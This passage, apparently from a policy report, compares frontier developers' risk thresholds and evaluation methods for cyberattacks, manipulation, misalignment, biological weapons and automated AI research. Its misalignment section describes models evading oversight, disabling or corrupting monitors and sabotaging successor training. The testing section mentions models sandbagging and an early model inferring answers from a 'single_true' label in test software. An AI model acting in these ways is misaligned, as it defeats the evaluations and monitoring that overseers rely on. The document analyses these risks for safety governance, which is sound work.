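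Google defines its cyber level in a single sentence, worded much like the risk thresholds described earlier. A model reaches the level if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The model doesn't have to work alone, so one that made skilled criminals much faster could qualify even if they directed every step. The sentence doesn't list the tasks or abilities that would be enough, so Google's testers have to work those out from their scenarios.

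Meta is more concrete. Its three cyber outcomes all involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and in each scenario the model makes the attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI:

- A model helps to break into an organisation whose security is typical of its kind, for example to hold its systems to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets.
- A model finds and exploits flaws in popular current software that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find.
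- A model automates fraud, from choosing victims and winning their trust to moving the money.

Testers can measure a model against the month of expert work, although they have to estimate how long people would have taken to find a flaw that the model found first. Meta's examples of the abilities needed for the fraud scenario include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money through chains of banks and digital wallets, neither of which requires a zero-day or an attack on a well-protected target.

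Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks. The policy doesn't explain why, but its definition of catastrophic risk may be part of the reason. An attack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be severe under OpenAI's definition, but it might not threaten humanity or destabilise the world, as Anthropic's definition requires. Anthropic also says the policy leaves other risks to its usage rules and its research on social effects, and it deals with legal duties in separate documents. It promises regular Risk Reports on at least the threats in the table, so it can discuss cyberattacks in those reports, but the table doesn't require particular protections at any level of hacking ability.

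The table below puts the weapons and cyber thresholds side by side in plain words.

| Developer and threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives a novice real help in making a known agent, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations or the search for useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a regulated or new biological agent with no human involved | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
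| Google, TCL | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant harm | None |
| Google, CCL | Gives the same people enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | None |
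| Anthropic, new weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new weapon | None |
| Meta, High | Contributes substantially to weapons work by less skilled cells, to skilled groups making or upgrading high-impact agents, or to new biological agents | Contributes substantially to cheaper break-ins, to finding flaws that take experts a month, or to large-scale fraud |
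| Meta, Critical | Could contribute to one of these scenarios while still in development, or would uniquely enable one if released, with no way to mitigate the risk | The same test, applied to the cyber scenarios |

### Manipulation

Only Google has a threshold specifically for manipulation. A model reaches it if, over the course of its conversations, it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if this results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Talking one user into a bad decision would not be enough, and neither would greatly changing people's opinions about something trivial.

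Google labels this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Google accepts that harm from manipulation would build up more slowly than harm from an attack, and that society has other defences. It treats these points as reasons to avoid very costly security, but keeps the level in its table.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists three ways the company handles the risks of persuasion outside that framework: its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures apply to every model, however persuasive it is, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide when a model has become dangerously good at persuasion. But a sudden rise in that ability wouldn't automatically lead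 to stronger protections under the Preparedness Framework.

Meta has no manipulation domain, but its fraud scenario covers one form of manipulation. A model that could win the trust of thousands of strangers and persuade them to hand over their savings might reach Meta's threshold. Using the same skill to change how people vote would match none of Meta's published scenarios. Anthropic's table has no row for fraud or for voter manipulation.

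### Misalignment

For threats from the model itself, developers have to describe a failure of control instead of an attack. Google's TCL for misalignment combines situational awareness, which is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, with stealth, which is the ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL when it has enough of both that Google cannot rule out, without additional protections, that it could significantly undermine human control. To place a model below this TCL, Google therefore has to show that it is safe, which its thresholds for misuse don't require.

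Google sets no CCL for misalignment alone. The higher levels in this part of its framework are about AI research, because Google thinks faster research worsens misalignment, misuse and wider social dangers at the same time.

Anthropic's row depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that would greatly and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how developers train its successors or judge their safety.

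A model could therefore be below Anthropic's threshold as a public chatbot and above it as an agent with access to the company's code. This threshold fits the threat better than a test of ability alone, because a model with no access to anything important has little to sabotage. A company could also cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more work and wider permissions, and testers who looked only at the model would miss the change.

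Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems with significant real-world impact, and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta tracks the failure of two safeguards, evaluation before release and monitoring in operation. Evaluation fails if new abilities appear faster than the company can test them, or if behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use. Monitoring fails if a model disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it, or learns to behave in ways they don't detect. Meta can lose control even if no model is trying to escape oversight, because its testing may fall behind new abilities.

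OpenAI's main table has no threshold for misalignment. OpenAI lists the related abilities among its Research Categories, each with a "potential response". The main response is a report on safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI calls for if a model is High or Critical in any tracked domain.

This arrangement makes sense if a misaligned model can do severe harm only by using some other dangerous ability, such as hacking. With Astra, OpenAI treated both misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself as routes to severe cyber harm. But a model could be good at evading oversight while remaining below High in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Google's TCL or one of Meta's scenarios might cover such a model. OpenAI could still investigate it but has no comparable threshold.

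### Benchmark limits and coloured lines

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It set numerical limits on how a model may behave in tests. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, xAI used a benchmark named MASK, which measures whether a model lies when it is under pressure to do so, and required a dishonesty rate below one in two.

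Outsiders can easily understand these limits, and a committee can't easily reinterpret them. However, both measure propensity instead of capability. A model that knew how to make a dangerous pathogen could pass the first limit by refusing to explain it, so passing is better evidence about whether safeguards work than about whether the model needs them. The limit on dishonesty is also lenient, because a model that lies in 49% of test cases would pass.

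Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It uses a yellow line and a red line to define three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the two organisations consider intolerable. In the green zone, a developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who has access. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release.

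The two organisations analyse each threat by its source, the setting in which the model runs and the abilities that would make the harm possible. The same ability can therefore mean different things in different settings, as in Anthropic's row on misalignment.

Their companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the scheme to leading models of the time and found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. For biology and chemistry, the report could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed threat modelling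 to support firmer conclusions.

These results date from July 2025, before OpenAI released any model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, so the finding on cyberattacks is weak evidence about current models. The result on persuasion is more useful for comparing tables, because OpenAI had removed that domain from its framework three months earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI found that most leading models had already reached the yellow line, or warning level, for persuasion. An overall picture of risk therefore depends heavily on which domains a developer chooses to rate. The result doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, since a yellow line is well below severe harm.

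### The same word at different heights

OpenAI reserves "Critical" for unprecedented kinds of threat, while Google's Critical Capability Levels require only a heightened risk of severe harm, which is closer to OpenAI's "High". A model that added severe expected harm by giving poorly equipped novices enough help to make known weapons could therefore reach Google's "critical" level but only OpenAI's "High".

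Meta's Critical rating depends less on how capable a model is. Meta can rate a model Critical if continuing to develop it could itself contribute substantially to a threat scenario, even before release. It can also do so if releasing the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. In the second case, the rating may depend on the release plan. Suppose a model is the only available tool that would let a small group carry out one of Meta's scenarios. The model might be High if Meta offered it only through its own servers with effective filters, but Critical if Meta planned to publish the weights, because users could then remove the protections.

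OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Under Meta's second condition, a model is not Critical if the developer can control its risk in the planned release, although Astra might still count as Critical if its development was dangerous in itself. A reader who knew only Meta's definition could easily think that OpenAI had released a model it could not make safe.

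Developers also define "High" differently. OpenAI's High level for biology covers help for novices with known agents. Meta's includes substantial help for a well-resourced group developing a new biological agent, which OpenAI could rate Critical. Meta therefore gives the same rating to models with very different abilities. This loses some information, but Meta doesn't have to decide whether an amateur with a known agent is less dangerous than a professional with a new one.

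Developers also use different terms for large-scale harm. OpenAI gives figures for "severe" harm, while Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds "systemic", which covers both the catastrophic risks defined in a Californian law and the systemic risks defined in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI can therefore apply two definitions of large-scale harm to the same model.

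### A line in one table and none in another

Suppose each of the four companies had built a model with the same hacking abilities as Astra. OpenAI would rate it Critical. Meta would probably rate it at least High, since finding unknown flaws in popular software is one of Meta's scenarios. Google would have to decide whether the uplift added severe expected harm. Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold, so the model would fall under one of its rows only on other grounds, for instance if it also had wide access to sensitive systems and might sabotage them.

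A model that could shift the beliefs of millions of people would meet a threshold at Google, and one that automated fraud would meet a threshold at Meta. A model that gave substantial help with a nuclear weapon could reach Google's weapons level. OpenAI has no level for such a model, but would consult the US government and consider stronger safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's weapons rows don't mention nuclear weapons.

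A company can still have protections against a danger that its table has no threshold for. Anthropic can restrict hacking requests under its usage rules, and OpenAI can ban accounts that run influence campaigns. But without a threshold, a company has not said in advance how much of the ability would be too much, or what it would do at that point. The public also can't conclude much from a missing rating. If one company announces a Critical cyber model and another announces nothing, the second company's model may be weaker, or its table may have no cyber threshold.

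There are reasons to tolerate some of this variety. Google describes its manipulation level as exploratory, and Meta describes its threat modelling for loss of control as being at an early stage. If every company had to adopt the same list now, they might all miss the same risk. For example, Meta's table has a row for skilled groups with known agents, which OpenAI's table lacks. That omission would be harder to notice if every company had copied OpenAI.

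The drawback of each developer setting its own thresholds is that protections begin at different points. Google argues that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry applies them to models with critical capabilities. Someone who can't get help from a well-protected model can try an equally capable one from a company that has no threshold for that kind of harm. Anthropic says developers may also disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, so it would prefer outside bodies to decide which companies must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

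## How tests decide whether a model has reached a level

Developers use indirect evidence to judge whether a model would give a terrorist "meaningful" help, because nobody can measure this directly. They start with inexpensive automated tests, then have experts probe the model by hand (red-teaming), and sometimes run controlled trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. A committee or a senior executive then decides the rating. Developers have used all of these methods in biology, often with inconclusive results.

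### From a threshold's wording to a score

OpenAI's High threshold for weapons concerns novices who want to make a known agent, so testing for it requires a theory of what stops novices today. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, as one of the main bottlenecks. OpenAI therefore gives the model four sets of questions about those skills. It bases the preset score for each set, called an indicative threshold, on how well human experts do. One set covers laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Twelve scientists with PhDs answered its questions, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%.

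A high score indicates danger only if the theory about novices is right and the questions measure the skill. The result also depends on the threshold a developer chooses. Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems from the nonprofit SecureBio. Some of the questions include images, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic used that average as its threshold in 2025, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the same experts. A model that scored 25% would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

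In red-teaming, specialists question a model without an answer key to score it against. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in spring 2025, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the models over three days and wrote a report on whether releasing them without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Specialists can follow up a surprising answer and notice an error that would ruin a real attempt, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions. But there are few such specialists, and their verdict depends on their own judgement.

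The Frontier Model Forum suggests choosing a test method to fit the question. Benchmarks can show whether a model has dangerous knowledge, expert red-teaming can show whether it can produce or judge ideas for a weapon, and trials with people can show whether it helps non-experts troubleshoot. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough to decide a rating.

### Ruling a level out and ruling it in

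Anthropic's system card for the two Claude 4 models distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has. A low score on an easy test is strong evidence of safety, because a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work could hardly coach a novice through it. But a high score proves little, because a model may answer questions well and still coach poorly. Rule-in tests must therefore be much harder, and they usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which are cheaper.

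Some tests can both rule a level out and help rule it in. Anthropic gave its models two long virology tasks, in which an AI agent had to design a workflow and write the laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant further evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, both in the middle range.

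Other results suggested that Opus 4 had not reached the level. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold was for a model to match or beat experts on 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model. The specialists from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

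The evidence was mixed, and the Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the time required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed any threshold it could not rule out. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this well before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold. It may therefore apply a safeguard under such a rule without believing that the model has the dangerous ability.

### Buffers and early warnings

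A model can become more capable after its developer finishes testing it. Users find better ways to prompt it, engineers connect it to new tools, and customers or thieves may train it further. A model just below a threshold when tested might therefore be above it a few months later.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would carry out a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of improvements in prompting and further training had accumulated. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results might rise before the next assessment. If a model was only just below the threshold, the executive in charge of the policy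 could limit growth in effective compute to less than the usual fourfold until the stronger safeguards were ready.

The size of the buffer depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a score of 80 marks the dangerous level and scores rise by about 10 points between assessments. A developer that wants one assessment's notice has to set its early warning at 70. If scores start rising by about 20 points instead, the warning has to move to 60, and more models that are harmless will set it off. Anthropic conceded that estimating future gains was very difficult.

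Some early-warning thresholds are based on an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, Anthropic's testing for automated AI research first checked whether models could do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Google's alert threshold, described earlier, also gives early warning.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score can rule out a level only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to test versions of a model without safety training, and to give the model at least some extra training in following instructions and using tools.

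Versions without safety training are not always available, and even they sometimes refuse. OpenAI deals with this by also calculating each score as if every refusal had been a correct answer. The results for Astra show how much this can matter:

| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
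| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra scores below the threshold on the tacit-knowledge questions by one method and above it by the other. The higher score is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, so readers need to know which method a developer used before comparing scores.

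A model's score also depends on how many attempts testers count. On a set of creative biology questions, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when testers took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would have no way of knowing which of the 30 answers was right. For the long virology tasks, it reported the best of five attempts or whether any of the five succeeded. Either choice may be reasonable, but it may change the rating when a score is near the threshold.

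Testers can also give a model too few resources. Anthropic compared RNA sequences designed by its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with the work of 57 people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, estimates that the people had two to ten times more resources, because the model's text allowance cost about $50 while skilled researchers worked for two to three hours. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the allowance or show how the score changes with it.

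Mistakes in a test can also make a model look more capable. In a protein-binding test, early versions of Astra were supposed to work out how many of five candidates would bind, but some inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. Models may also recognise that they are being tested or deliberately underperform, and either would make their scores less reliable.

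### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic's most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from a controlled trial with people. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. Anthropic reported these scores:

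| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had calculated that uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, and every participant in the trial made at least one critical mistake. Even so, Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, and it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, although the trial had used an early, probably weaker version of that model.

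The decision makes sense given how uncertain the ratio was. If we take the margins in the table at face value, the uplift from Opus 4 could have been anywhere between 1.3 times (50% against 38%) and 6.3 times (76% against 12%). That crude range includes both of Anthropic's limits. A buffer for later improvements would also have used up much of the gap between 2.53 and 2.8.

No model could have reached the worrying ratio of five in this trial, because a plan can't score more than 100% and the control group scored 25%, which limited the uplift to four times. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because a model would have had to raise the average to 105%. The trial could therefore help to show that a model was below the threshold, but could hardly show that one had reached it.

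Anthropic described written plans as much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge. It still kept a similar limit for the trial, to be conservative. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic as calling its use of ASL-3 measures "precautionary and provisional".

Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August it treated GPT-5 as High on the same precautionary basis. By the end of that summer, two leading developers had put strong safeguards on models without having shown that the models met the thresholds as written.

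### Novices in a laboratory

While those companies were making their decisions, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave about half of them only the internet, and the other half the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

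The 153 participants, 77 with AI and 76 without it, attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that posed little danger. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

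AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a substantial gain.

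Experts had expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that forecasts for completing the central tasks averaged 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by someone who worked on the trial, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk.

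But the trial can't show that AI makes no difference. So few people finished the central tasks that the researchers had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The statistical range around the main result also allows for a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, which is more than the ten percentage points that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposed as the threshold for a dangerous laboratory coach. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process as one project, so success in the trial would not have shown that someone could make a weapon.

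The trial also tested the theory behind many automated tests, that a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops novices. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA, which requires choosing the right fragments and reagents, was much harder than expected, and the models often suggested wrong sequences. A developer that tests mainly for tacit knowledge may therefore miss other obstacles that stop novices.

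### Why trials on paper and at the bench disagree

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, gave a very different result. Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the question sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

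Participants in both studies used models from the middle of 2025, and some in each used Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference. The tasks were different, though. Zhang and colleagues' study counted a correct answer as success, while people in the laboratory had to carry out the work by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and try again. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

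Novices also may not notice when a model is wrong. Experts write the questions in most benchmarks and use the correct technical terms, but a novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the reply. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Another reason is how researchers count success. Graders usually give a written plan credit for each correct step, but a real attempt fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The average mark is 50%, but the chance of completing the project is only about 3%. A model that raises every step to 80% raises the average mark by 1.6 times and the chance of completion about tenfold, to 33%. Now suppose one step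 is impossible for a novice, with or without the model, and the model raises the other four from 50% to 80%. The average mark still rises by 1.6 times, from 40% to 64%, but the chance of completion stays at zero. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a written-plan trial reports only an average, so the critical mistakes in Anthropic's trial matter as much as its ratio.

Trials with people can also underestimate what a model makes possible. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is one of the most useful things to show a model. This may not have held them back, since participants who used AI more or uploaded more images were no more successful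 at growing cells. A real attacker might be more motivated or more skilled with AI than a paid volunteer, and other people may later build tools that make a model easier to use. METR concludes that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and it advises against relying on them alone.

The laboratory trial is the better evidence for a threshold about novices, because a novice would have to make a weapon, not just describe one. But the trial tested models from 2025, and the people who advise on thresholds now have to decide how far its result applies to much stronger models.

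### When a test saturates

A test is saturated when models score too highly for the results to be useful to developers. A saturated rule-out test can't rule anything out, since every new model passes it. Its scores may also stop showing which model is more capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first of Anthropic's long virology tasks in May 2025. Claude Mythos 5.1, a far stronger model in general, scored 0.81 in September 2026. The scoring methods may have differed, but the test evidently doesn't measure much of what changed between the two models.

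An earlier Claude model had already beaten the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test before Anthropic tested Opus 4. METR explains that companies could use biology benchmark scores to help rule out a dangerous level as long as models did worse than experts. Once models did better than experts on most of these benchmarks, the scores could no longer clearly rule out that level, and companies needed evidence that takes longer to gather.

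Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with model releases. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while participants were still at work. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials, since the best biology benchmarks also cost about $0.4 million to $2.9 million. It proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests used between trials are still reliable. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

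Developers can also write harder tests. For its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI has replaced two older tests with three in which a model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments, so it can't find the answers online or recall them from its training. Setting a threshold for a new test is difficult because nobody knows which score corresponds to a real danger. OpenAI based its preliminary thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

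The remaining option is to apply the safeguards and spend less effort on determining whether the model has reached the level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company may do this when the necessary protections are already in place. This is safe as long as the protections work, but a mistaken rating needlessly restricts people with legitimate uses. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all questions about biology blocked, and by August 2026 it was trying to let more researchers through. Nobody can tell whether such restrictions are justified without establishing whether the model meets the threshold.

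### The biology ratings of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with a High rating in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four question sets. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Astra scored below the threshold on the fourth set, which covers errors in published procedures and which OpenAI doesn't describe as saturated. OpenAI says further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. The rating is therefore best read as a decision to keep strong safeguards while the evidence remains unclear.

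The case that Astra is below Critical is firmer. Astra scored below the preliminary threshold on all four current tests, and far below it on three. In the closest test, the model has to predict how well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost exactly the same as OpenAI's previous model. These tests are easier than designing a new agent from scratch, so low scores help rule the level out. But the tests measure only some of the abilities a weapons designer would need, and OpenAI expects to revise the thresholds.

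SecureBio also tested Astra before its release and recorded its highest scores yet on the Virology Capabilities Test. A version of Astra without safeguards produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on a test of evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method in the answer would be efficient or reliable, so it may not work in practice.

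Anthropic's ratings for Mythos 5.1 follow the same pattern. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but says it is difficult to be fully confident. It had been more definite about Fable 5 in August, when *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said the company's assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, although its evidence was mixed. Biologists who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of two out of four, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. No expert rated it the equal of a world leader in the field. The testers reported that it rarely had new ideas,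 presented guesses as figures, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

In a separate exercise, biologists working with experts in AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher on average, but the judges could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is some evidence that the model can substitute for specialists, but five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and there was no comparison team without AI.

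Anthropic held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, it had already found the question much less clear. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the newer model is probably below the threshold, but objects that the verdict depends heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also criticises Anthropic for reporting no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, although Anthropic had given outsiders access to check other risks. It calls for an independent assessor to see the unpublished data and state a conclusion publicly.

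Government testers have access to some of the evidence that companies withhold. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests itself and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes for AI safety. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only general findings with the company. The UK AI Security Institute has published some of its work on biology, and reported in 2025 that models had surpassed experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. This finding agrees with the developers' own benchmark results, but it does not show how much a novice could do in a laboratory with such a model.

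## Why the threshold for automated AI research is hard to define

Developers worry about automated AI research because it could speed up AI development and so bring every other threshold closer. That makes its threshold harder to define than the one for biological weapons, where developers know which disaster they want to prevent. OpenAI took about seven months to get from its first model rated High for cybersecurity to its first rated Critical. At twice the pace of development, it would have had about three and a half months to prepare safeguards, and at five times the pace, about six weeks.

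Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a row for automated research partly because faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in the table develop very quickly. OpenAI worries that if its oversight falls behind, people could lose control of the system. Google also considers theft, since someone with unrestricted access to such a model could use it to build more powerful ones.

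In principle, Anthropic's row covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier to measure.

### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

The three companies define their thresholds as follows, in plain words.

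| Developer and threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past |
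| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |
| Anthropic, first test | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, second test | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

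A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is about who does the work and the second is about how fast the work goes, and these can change independently. If progress depended mainly on waiting for new chips, a model could replace a whole research department and barely change the pace. Progress could also accelerate a great deal while people still did an essential part of the work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company had overlooked this second possibility in its argument.

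OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. Its example of the faster pace is a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, in four weeks. If OpenAI waited for that pace to last several months, it would go through three or four generations before it could confirm the rating.

The thresholds also differ in the speedup they require. A company whose research automation had tripled the pace of progress could be well past Anthropic's twofold threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google would have to decide whether the speedup was "substantial". A tripling surely would be, but a 40% increase would be harder to judge.

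### What doubled progress means

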